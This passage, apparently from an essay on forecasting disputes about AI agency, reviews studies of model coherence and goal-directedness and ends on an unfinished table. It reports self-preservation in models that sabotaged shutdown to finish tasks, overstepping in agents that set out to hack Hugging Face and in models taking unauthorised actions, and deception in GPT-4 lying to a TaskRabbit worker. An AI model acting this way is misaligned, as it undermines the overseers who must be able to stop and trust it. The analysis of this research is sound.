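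The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of self-resolving markets. It likens them to bubbles, because the asset has no value apart from what later traders say. It also discusses a market that correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes when scientists repeated earlier studies. The repeats took so long that the organisers settled the bets at the final prices, but this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders expected real outcomes when they bet.

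The assumption of independent evidence is a serious problem for disputes about AI agency. Researchers read the same papers and argue with the same few dozen people, so a hundred forecasts may contain only a handful of separate reasons. And if the dispute is purely conceptual, there may be no true answer for evidence to support. Such a market makes more sense when the question is factual but will take 50 years to settle, and the forecasters have looked at different data.

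### AI judges

Language models are cheap and quick, and several researchers have tried them as judges. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since resolved. They let the models search the web but told them to use only information from before the decision. Each model judged each market three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome in 90% of cases, Qwen Max in 89%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88%, GPT-4o in 78% and a search version of GPT-4o in 71%.

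A model can match a market's outcome and still be wrong. The final answer in the Zelensky market was that he hadn't worn a suit, so a model that looked at the photographs and disagreed would have lost a point. If token holders vote the way they have bet, a model that predicts their votes perfectly will also reproduce their bias. Wen and colleagues don't say how often a model would have matched the outcome by always answering No. An instruction to ignore later news is also hard to enforce on a live web search.

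They also tried using models to predict disputes. The best model, given only the rules, was 57% accurate at identifying which markets people would dispute, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes depend mainly on events, not wording, but the models may also have been poor at spotting ambiguity in rules. Either way, a model's approval of a draft question shouldn't be very reassuring.

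*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether several models together resolve questions more accurately than one. Kota gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 the same search results for each of 1,189 Kalshi questions and compared their answers with Kalshi's rulings. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. Weighting the three models' separate votes by confidence raised accuracy to 83.4%. When the models discussed each question before answering, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models that were confident but wrong led others to abandon correct answers.

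Voting helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Three judges with independent errors, each right 82% of the time, would reach about 91% by majority vote. But when all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. That implies about 71% accuracy on the remaining questions, which Kota suggests leaving to people.

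Bosse and colleagues' system did better. An expert spent an average of 13 minutes checking each of 100 questions and found only two wrong answers, besides the two annulments the system missed. But the system had written these questions itself and kept only those it rated as very certain to be resolvable, so they were much easier to judge than a dispute over a suit. All the models in these studies are older or smaller than the best ones now available, and their successors will probably make fewer factual mistakes.

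An AI judge has one advantage in a conceptual dispute, which is that the two sides can test it more than any human judge would tolerate. They can fix the model and the instructions in advance, then try them on fifty imagined outcomes to see where the judge draws the line. But the same model must still be available when the question resolves, and companies do retire old models. A company may also have trained its model to talk about AI and goals in a particular way, and three models may agree because they learned from the same texts. It would be safer to have the model read the transcripts and count how often a system kept working after being told to stop, and to have a person both sides trust decide whether that shows a goal.

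## Worked case: does coherence rise with capability?

Two papers from October 2026 describe the same body of research differently. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) states that language models become more coherent with scale (roughly, their size). *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) says it is disputed whether coherence rises or falls with capability. This is the kind of empirical question that remained once the two sides had stopped arguing about coherence theorems. Researchers have now measured how coherence changes with capability in several ways, and their results conflict.

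The claim that coherence falls as capability rises goes back to a survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023). In March 2023 he proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four listed 60 entities, covering AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Without knowing his theory, one group then ranked all 60 by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

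The rankers agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed greatly about coherence, perhaps because the instructions described coherence in three ways. They asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. In the comments on RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique of later work on the theory, one reader pointed out that an entity can do well on some of these measures and worse on others. A thermostat does very well on the first two because it has one simple aim. A person with many complicated aims will do worse on them, even if those aims don't conflict.

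Sohl-Dickstein himself gave other reasons for caution. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but look less so because people understand less of what crows do. He also suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with ten times the capability and half the coherence would then be five times as effective, which would still be a concern if it had bad aims.

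The survey measured how coherent things seemed to the six people who ranked them, so it can't settle how language models behave. But a question writer can use Sohl-Dickstein's accompanying claim that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should worry more about AI systems that consistently pursue the wrong goal.

### Whether a model's preferences fit together

The best-known evidence that coherence rises with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices.

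A model may choose differently on different tries, so they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the standard bell curve's running total, which turns a gap between means into a probability. If the parrot's mean utility is one point above another outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time.

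Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer cycles of preference like the one behind the money pump. The largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce them in 25%. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

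Some of the order in these preferences may come from the question format. In one experiment, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model about the same countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" in every comparison. When they removed that option, the model again ranked the countries.

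The finding means that a forced choice can elicit a ranking from a model that would otherwise decline to give one. An agent that values all lives equally is coherent, so the finding doesn't show that GPT-4o is incoherent. Khan and colleagues tested only one model on one topic, so their result isn't evidence about how coherence changes with model size.

Mazeika and colleagues have answered a related complaint, that models often favour whichever option comes first. They ask each question in both orders and average the results, and they argue that a model which always says "A" is expressing indifference, as a person might. Averaging does give the two options equal utilities in such a case, but it can't distinguish indifference from Thornley's preferential gaps, because that requires improving one of the options.

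Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did improve the options. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier list and used another AI model to write seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best with the original in the middle. The versions might range, for example, from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. The tested models then chose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model picks the fourth version over some outcome half the time, it should pick the fifth over that outcome at least as often.

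Comparing one ladder against one outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, so every model has 3,000 curves. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one rung to the next. Across 16 set-ups the average was 59.5%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, reached 80.1%. The models could usually identify the better rung, picking the higher one about 97% of the time when they compared two rungs of the same ladder directly. In the worst cases, preferences formed a cycle in which a model preferred A to B, and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A. A fixed list of outcomes could not have revealed these cycles.

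Larger models did not reliably score higher. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Letting a model reason first made a larger difference, raising GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family, from 25.3% to 58.2%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the claim that coherence emerges with scale. They add that the effect of size is hard to isolate because companies often train small models to imitate large ones (distillation).

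Under strict monotonicity, a single lost trial out of 20 can make a curve dip and fail. Many failures must have been small, because on average a curve that never falls could account for about 93% of the variation in the win rates. But the test also passes completely flat curves, so a model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of exactly 50% at every rung and score 100%. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, which may explain some of its lead, and it had also written the ladders.

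### Whether a model gives the same answer twice

Other researchers have looked at how much a model's answers vary when someone repeats the question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to test Sohl-Dickstein's theory this way, and he is one of the co-authors. They split a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

If a model always answers B when the right answer is A, its error is all bias. If its answers scatter, more of the error is variance. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance. The reasoning behind this measure is that an AI system with a wrong goal would fail in the same direction each time, while a "hot mess" would fail differently on each try.

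Hägele and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts per item. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The results for model size were mixed. As models in the Qwen3 family grew, this share fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance.

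Variance's share of the sum of squared bias and variance can mislead because it rises whenever squared bias shrinks proportionally faster than variance. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 as a model grows, and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, variance's share rises from 25% to 50% even though variance has halved.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.05 |
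| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share due to variance | 25% | 50% |

The total error drops by three-quarters and the variance halves, but the incoherent share doubles. Someone who read only the last row would think the larger model had become more erratic.

RobertM gave the extreme example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. He wrote that this model would count as hugely incoherent, but he saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests. He also objected that the researchers gave "incoherence" a technical meaning and then drew conclusions that depended on its ordinary meaning.

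Two co-authors replied under his post. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment. The revised abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier version used "incoherence". In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues now report an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error incoherence.

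The other author defended the measure. He wrote that AI companies already work hard to reduce the total error, and he wanted to know what the remaining failures would look like. If RobertM's model pursued a wrong goal, he thought it probably wouldn't be the same goal each time, and he considered that a much better position to be in. He also counted two of three experimental settings as showing a robust rise in incoherence with intelligence. But those two were the 2023 survey and the imitation optimiser, so neither involved repeatedly questioning a language model that people use.

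David Johnston, another commenter, gave the best argument for caring about the share. Yudkowsky and others expect AI systems to become very good at achieving things before developers can make them want the right things. Such a system would know how to get what it wanted, so it should fail consistently. High variance with low bias would be some evidence against that view. Johnston called the study's evidence extremely weak but was glad that someone had found a way to examine the question. Another commenter objected that good players of many games randomise on purpose, so the measure could count their skill as noise.

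*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* criticizes the finding about reasoning length. It suggests that on many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, longer reasoning would go with more scattered answers because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

Graham's team reanalyzed the study's raw data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model departs from its own most common answer. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge exam, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three model families, so the large models were more consistent by these measures. The same happened on a set of difficult science questions.

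Graham and colleagues also explain why the variance share behaves differently. On multiple-choice questions, it is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number that are wrong. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, because its rare mistakes follow no pattern. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The measure is defensible as a description of errors, which is what the original authors say they wanted, but it is close to backwards as a description of the models.

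The four replacements have a weakness too. They will tend to fall as a model becomes more accurate, even if nothing else about it changes, because a model that always gets the answer right never disagrees with itself. For a dispute about preferences or aims, it would be better to repeat questions that don't depend on knowledge.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 such questions for their own experiment. They wanted short questions with one clear reading, where a sensible agent would not be indifferent, such as whether to drive home after four beers. They put each one to a model 20 times, and a judge model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They then computed the entropy

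H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the fraction of answers in group k. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions. Twenty answers that split evenly between two positions count as 2, and a split of 19 to 1 counts as about 1.2.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 on the measure. Models with extra training on narrow material did much worse. One that had been trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. The measure is good for detecting incoherence, but nearly all the commercial models score so close to 1 that it has little room to show a rise in coherence with capability. The researchers warn that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent, and that the questions they count as clear-cut are largely those that companies already train models to answer consistently.

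### Three wordings, one set of results

If the two sides gave up the word "coherence", as Chalmers recommends, much of this dispute would disappear. They could agree that larger models have fewer preference cycles on a fixed list of options, that their answers to exam questions vary less, and that variance's share of their error sometimes rises on hard questions. They would still disagree about what happens to preferences when the options change, and about which of these facts predicts how future systems will fail. A forecasting question can address the first disagreement directly, provided its wording doesn't decide the answer.

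With reasoning on, strict monotonicity in the GPT-5.4 family was 58.2% for Nano, 74.3% for Mini and 58.6% for the standard model, which is the largest. Suppose three people had each written a question about this family before anyone ran the test.

"Is the largest model more coherent than the smallest?" resolves Yes. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, or about 12 curves out of 3,000.

The question "Does coherence rise at each step from the smallest model to the largest?" resolves No, because coherence falls by 15.7 points from Mini to the standard model.

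The question "Is the largest model at least ten points more coherent than the smallest?" also resolves No. Any margin above 0.4 points would have reversed the first answer.

A margin is useful because chance alone can produce small differences. If all 3,000 curves were independent, random variation would typically shift the difference between two models by a little over one point. But the 30 curves from one ladder share the same seven texts. In the worst case, each ladder provides only one independent observation, and the typical shift is about seven points. Without a margin, a 0.4-point difference would resolve the question Yes almost at random, so a forecaster who had given Yes 90% would have been right mostly by luck.

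The writer also has to specify the reasoning setting. With reasoning off, the three scores were 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. The largest model then beats the smallest by 16 points, so the question with the ten-point margin resolves Yes, although coherence still falls from the middle model to the largest.

The choice of measure matters as much as the wording. Ajayi and colleagues report four measures for the same models, all with reasoning enabled.

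| Measure | Nano | Mini | Standard | Largest above smallest? | Rises at each step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves that never fall | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% | Yes | No |
| Correct choices between rungs of one ladder | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Fit of the nearest curve that never falls | 0.928 | 0.962 | 0.914 | No | No |
| Curves with a statistically reliable trend | 76.8% | 70.0% | 66.3% | No | No |

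Someone could fairly cite the second row as evidence that coherence rises with capability, or the last as evidence that it falls, because the two rows measure different things. The second mostly checks whether a model can tell a better outcome from a worse one, and the last whether a model responds to the rungs at all. A writer who chose a row after seeing the results could have obtained either answer.

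### A draft question

Two people on opposite sides could agree on the following before anyone has results.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the largest model have more coherent preferences than the smallest in at least two of three model families, in tests finished by 1 September 2027? |
| Models | The newest families of text models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell on 1 June 2027. From each, the adjudicator takes the cheapest model, the most expensive, and the one with the middle price. They count as smallest, largest and middle. Each model reasons at its highest setting. |
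| Main measure | The share of curves that never fall, on 100 new seven-rung ladders. Each ladder meets ten other outcomes, 20 times per rung, half in each order. Models may answer "no preference", which counts as half a win, and so does a refusal. Within each family, the adjudicator drops any curve that is completely flat for one of the three models. |
| Second measure | The effective number of incompatible positions on the 175 questions that Graham and colleagues used, with 20 answers to each and the same judge model for every family. |
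| Margin | A family counts as a rise if the largest model scores at least ten points above the smallest on the main measure and no more than ten points below the middle one. Its effective number of positions must not exceed the smallest model's by more than 0.1. |
| Adjudicator | A named researcher, with a named deputy, who works for none of the three companies and has not published on the dispute. The adjudicator writes the ladders after forecasting closes, publishes every answer, and applies these rules as written. |
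| Annulment | A family drops out if its company sells fewer than three models or if fewer than 300 of its 1,000 curves remain. If two families are left, both must show a rise. If fewer than two are left, the question is annulled. |

Most of these clauses respond to a problem in one of the studies. The neutral answer is included because GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappeared, and the rule about flat curves stops a model that always answers "A" from getting a perfect score. Using new ladders prevents developers from training on them, a problem Marcus raised with Scott Alexander's five prompts. The second measure works only as a veto, because it can detect a model that contradicts itself badly but can't distinguish between two models that are both doing well.

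The condition on the middle model would change one of the earlier answers. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 cleared the ten-point margin over Nano but scored 12.8 points below Mini, so its family would not count as a rise. The two sides might prefer to leave this condition out. They should decide based on what each of them means by "rises", before either has a result it wants to defend.

The annulment clause needs care because annulment may be more likely under one answer than another. If large models become very decisive, they may pick the same option at every rung. Their curves would then be flat, and the question could be annulled when preferences are most stable. The adjudicator can reduce this risk by testing the ladders on another model first and choosing outcomes close in appeal to the rungs, so that the win rates can vary.

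The tests would be expensive but feasible. Each of the nine models would have to make 140,000 choices, a third as many as in the original experiment, for a total of 1.26 million. The reduction comes from using ten comparison outcomes instead of 30, which loses little information because curves from the same ladder are so similar.

Price is an imperfect proxy for capability, and the question also relies on an auxiliary assumption about distillation that no rule can remove. If small models inherit their coherence from large ones, the question could resolve No even though capability does produce coherence. Each person should write down how likely they think this is.

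Last, both sides need to say what they would conclude from each answer, and some of the researchers have partly done so. Sohl-Dickstein's statement covers what a Yes would imply. Ajayi and colleagues wrote that scores near 100% in every category of values, together with choices that remain predictable, would substantially strengthen the case that models have coherent values. That condition concerns the level of coherence, whereas the draft question is about the trend. The draft would resolve Yes if three model families each went from 60% to 72%, even though more than a quarter of the curves would still fail.

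Suppose the larger claim is that when the most capable AI systems of 2035 do harm, they will mostly be pursuing some consistent aim. The person who expects coherence to rise gives this claim a 60% chance of being true and the draft question a 60% chance of resolving Yes. The doubter gives the claim a 20% chance and a Yes a 30% chance. Their commitments might be as follows, using invented but consistent numbers.

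| Result | The person who expects a rise | The doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Goes to 70%. Training for results seems to make preferences more stable as well. | Goes to 34%. Preferences do become steadier, though failures on long tasks may still vary from one attempt to the next. |
| No | Goes to 45%. Distillation may explain part of it, but a strong effect of capability should have shown through. | Goes to 14%. Developers can make models more capable without making their preferences more stable. |
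| Annulled | Stays at 60%. | Stays at 20%. |

They are 40 points apart now, and would be 36 points apart after a Yes and 31 after a No. Most of the disagreement would remain either way, because it concerns whether choices between imaginary outcomes are evidence of what a system will do. Graham's team cites work by Zhou and Ackerman in which models' stated preferences did not predict their behaviour on real tasks. If the doubter is relying mainly on that result, the two should write their next question about behaviour.

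## Worked case: does a system have goals of its own?

People can agree on everything a system did and still disagree about whether it had a goal. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which asks mathematicians for precise definitions of goals and beliefs, notes that the agents got this goal from another AI agent, not a human. Someone could accept that account and say the agents were only following instructions that happened to come from another AI. Someone else might grant that they had a goal but deny that it was their own.

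"Of its own" is as ambiguous as "goal". A user or another system can give a system a goal, or its developers can deliberately train it to have one, as when they train a model to be helpful. A system might also acquire a goal by accident during training. AI safety researchers worry most about accidental goals because nobody chose them, so a forecasting question about a system's own goals should explicitly exclude goals from the other sources.

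### What counts as having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. It is easier to predict a chess program by assuming that it wants to win than by working through its code, and on Dennett's view that is enough to say it has a goal. Critics reply that a trained network only produces outputs that statistically fit its inputs, so it has no real beliefs or desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) answers that if treating a system as an agent helps explain it, that is at least good evidence that it is one.

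Other philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, hold that a system wants something only if it contains a representation of that thing and the representation helps produce its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some language agents pass this test easily, because they keep text files that state in English what they have observed and what they want. A stricter philosopher may also require a human-like internal organisation, which these agents lack. The argument also does little to show that an agent has goals of its own, since a person usually supplied the wants in the files.

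The intentional stance is also harder to apply to a language model than to a dog. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people know roughly what animals want, so they can work out what a dog believes by watching where it looks for food. They know neither what a language model wants nor what it believes. A model that deletes a file may want to hide something, or it may believe the user wanted the file gone.

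In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues warn that people fill this gap with their own expectations. In the 1970s several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

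Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on whether AI systems secretly pursue harmful goals. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. As recently as August 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* treated the deception in a single disclosed incident as evidence of instrumental goals, though it called the evidence anecdotal.

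Summerfield's team also compares a language model to an actor. An audience that watches an actor play a gangster learns little about what the actor does at home. The comparison is a good reason to distrust evidence from a single dramatic scenario. It is less persuasive if a model plays the same part in every setting, because someone who agrees with Dennett would then say that the part is the model's character.

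### Putting a number on it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Suppose getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1. A mouse that pursues cheese with some degree of skill, and is otherwise as random as possible, goes towards it with probability

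P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how reliably it picks the better option. At β = 0 it flips a coin, and as β grows it almost never misses. The observer picks whichever β predicts the real mouse best, then compares the average logarithmic score with that of a random guess among the n available actions:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P(action) − log(1/n)]

For this mouse, the best β is log 2, which gives exactly 80%. With natural logarithms, the score is (0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that wandered at random would score zero. Those scores match common sense, but a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese would explain its movements equally well.

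MEG depends on the researcher having thought of the right goal. If the mouse is after a patch of shade, its score for cheese may be low. If the researcher allows any goal at all, including "do exactly what I did", every perfectly predictable system gets the top score. This is Shah's construction again, and MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by looking only at outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up. They say that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. The score can also change when the surroundings do, so a goal that fits a system's behaviour in a test may not fit it elsewhere.

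Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three explain the run. Someone could offer it bread to rule out one of these explanations, but there would always be finer distinctions to test. They conclude that the score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system. Dennett's followers can accept this. A forecasting question can still work if it names one goal and one rival explanation and asks only which predicts better.

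Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, were bothered by something else, which is that a system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to. They asked how much of its ability a model uses:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with slightly inaccurate readings. It could measure each block any number of times. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should allow it to build one of 17 cm, and it builds one of 16 cm. Its score is then 1/2.

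Most of the eight models the researchers tested in spring 2025 scored below the maximum. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The method assumes that small tasks reveal a model's full ability and that the model can combine the steps. The researchers say it also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model with a hidden goal could score well by doing the assigned task diligently.

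In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model as well. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B walk through mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the model wanted keys, but it may have picked them up because keys usually matter in the games and puzzles it has read about.

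The team then trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, and the model's moves broadly fitted the map. Fodor's followers ask for this sort of evidence. It counts only if the model uses the information the probes found, which the match between map and moves supports but doesn't prove. Here too, the researchers supplied the goal.

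Rajcic and Søgaard had less success with probes. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. They take this to show that systems can store the same goal in many different ways. But comparing the raw weights of separate networks is much harder than reading one network's activity while it runs, so the result is weaker evidence against probes than it sounds.

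Some newer work relies on judges instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a protocol whose ratings include whether a system keeps its goals when something distracts it, which would be easy enough to check. But it also includes a rating for "endogenous, self-directed agency", and to give that rating a judge must already have decided whether the system has goals of its own.

### Models that resisted being shut down

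In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models had interfered with a shutdown so that they could finish a task. Many people read this as self-preservation. (Palisade's own researchers have said that they never claimed the models had a general wish to survive.)

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team describes a similar test with instructions that gave the shutdown priority over the task. The models stopped resisting, even when the team told them that newer models would replace them. They also didn't resist under the original instructions if the shutdown came after they had finished the task. Google had an interest in a reassuring answer, since one of the models was its own, but the same changes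 also stopped two OpenAI models from resisting.

Palisade had meanwhile clarified its own instructions and found that this reduced the resistance without ending it. The team at Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and agreed that it worked less well than their own. They argue that behaviour in this test depends too much on the wording to reveal a mild preference for survival, though they don't claim to have ruled one out.

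A question written before the follow-up could have asked: "If the instructions say clearly that shutdown takes priority, will the models resist in fewer than 1% of trials?" Suppose that someone who believed in self-preservation had given this 20%, and someone who suspected a muddle had given it 90%. The answer under Google DeepMind's wording was Yes, so their Brier penalties would have been 0.64 and 0.01. An onlooker who had thought the two readings equally likely would have ended up with

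(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

for self-preservation.

The question would also have needed to specify whose wording to use and what counts as resisting. A test using Palisade's wording might have resolved it No, so the two sides could have agreed beforehand to use one wording or to average the results from several. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as resisting, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance, including cases where a model looked around for a while and then complied.

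A question about shutdown after the task would have been a better test. A model with a weak wish to survive might still obey a clear order and so pass the first test. Once its work was finished, its only reason to resist shutdown would be to keep running.

Neither question could have settled the argument in the comments on Google DeepMind's write-up. One commenter said that the models had worked out that staying on would help them finish their task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. One of the investigators replied that this was a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, tied to one task, and was no extra evidence that training had made models want to preserve themselves in general. The commenter thought the general kind was just the narrow kind applied to more tasks. They accepted the same results but disagreed about what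 to call them and how much to worry.

The commenter did predict, however, that such reasoning will grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. There is some evidence on whether such a trend exists. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 test situations and measured how often 23 models did things their operators had not authorised. Six features were strategic, such as whether anyone was monitoring the model, and should matter to a system with goals of its own. The other six included the date and explicit instructions to behave. The two groups explained about equal shares of the changes in behaviour. Overall, strategic features did not have a larger effect on more capable models, though there was some evidence that these models reacted more to a conflict between their goals and people's.

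The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also published the warning about chimps, says in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* that the results support the view that earlier incidents partly reflected genuine misalignment. That reading seems a little generous, because one of the two strongest strategic features was whether the instructions gave the model an explicit aim. The institute also admits that the equal split depends on which features the researchers chose, and that they don't know why conflict has an effect. Models may be pursuing their own goals, or the conflict may just draw their attention to an action they could take.

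### Two questions people have already asked

One question from FRI's interviews was about power-seeking. As McCaslin and colleagues summarise it, the question resolves Yes if, by 2050, developers "must attempt to disable or destroy" an AI that cost more than $5 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour. The examples include acquiring significant resources, controlling financial accounts, manipulating people, spreading copies of itself and hacking.

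A system might do anything on that list because someone told it to. A criminal could direct an expensive model to hack a bank, and the model's developers could then disable it. The summary would seem to count this as a Yes, although only the criminal was seeking power. An assistant that pays its owner's bills also controls a financial account. The Hugging Face agents are a harder case because the instruction to hack came from a machine.

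The condition about developers makes the question worse because it measures their reaction. A cautious company that switches off a model at the first odd transfer of money produces a Yes, while a reckless one that leaves a far more dangerous model running produces a No. "Must" could also mean either that the developers had no choice or only that they thought it wise to act. The price may become outdated too, because a system that costs $5 million today could be much cheaper to build by 2050.

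These faults matter less for the question's original purpose, which was to find events that would change forecasts of extinction. It is alarming if the makers of a large AI system have to destroy it, regardless of whose goal it was pursuing. But a Yes is not good evidence that AI systems have goals of their own unless the adjudicator also reports where the goal came from.

The best shared crux in FRI's adversarial collaboration has a different problem, which is that one of its conditions is ambiguous. The condition was that models could avoid deactivation "in the wild", which FRI explained as successfully resisting shutdown attempts outside a controlled environment. After FRI published the study, a reader asked which of two things this meant. A model might rent computers from several cloud companies, pay in different ways, and keep spare copies running in case one company cut it off. Or it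 might break into secure private computing clusters and run itself across them. The reader thought the second was much harder than the crux's other conditions, because the leading models need specialised hardware and humans would need a team of engineers to do it.

A worried participant and a sceptic could easily have had different versions in mind when forecasting. The wording also leaves out who is trying to shut the model down. The criteria should name the opponent, since one cloud company is a much weaker opponent than several governments, and specify how long the model has to resist shutdown.

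Even with better wording, the crux would be about ability. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). A model that evades shutdown when an evaluator asks it to has shown a dangerous capability, but not a propensity to use it.

### A draft question about self-preservation

A question about propensity needs a test in which more mundane explanations would lead to a different result. Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives* (March 2026), give five principles for building one. The behaviour should have several plausible causes and should not be expected from the model's training. The user's wishes should be clear, nothing in the setting should nudge the model towards misbehaving, and the situation should be realistic. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, explains that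 such care is needed because a worrying action can come from simple confusion.

Summerfield and colleagues suspect that a model given two conflicting instructions would respond just as inconsistently when choosing which dessert to recommend as when choosing whether to shut down. Researchers can test this by running the same experiment twice, once with the shutdown choice and once with a harmless one.

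| Part | Text |
|---|---|
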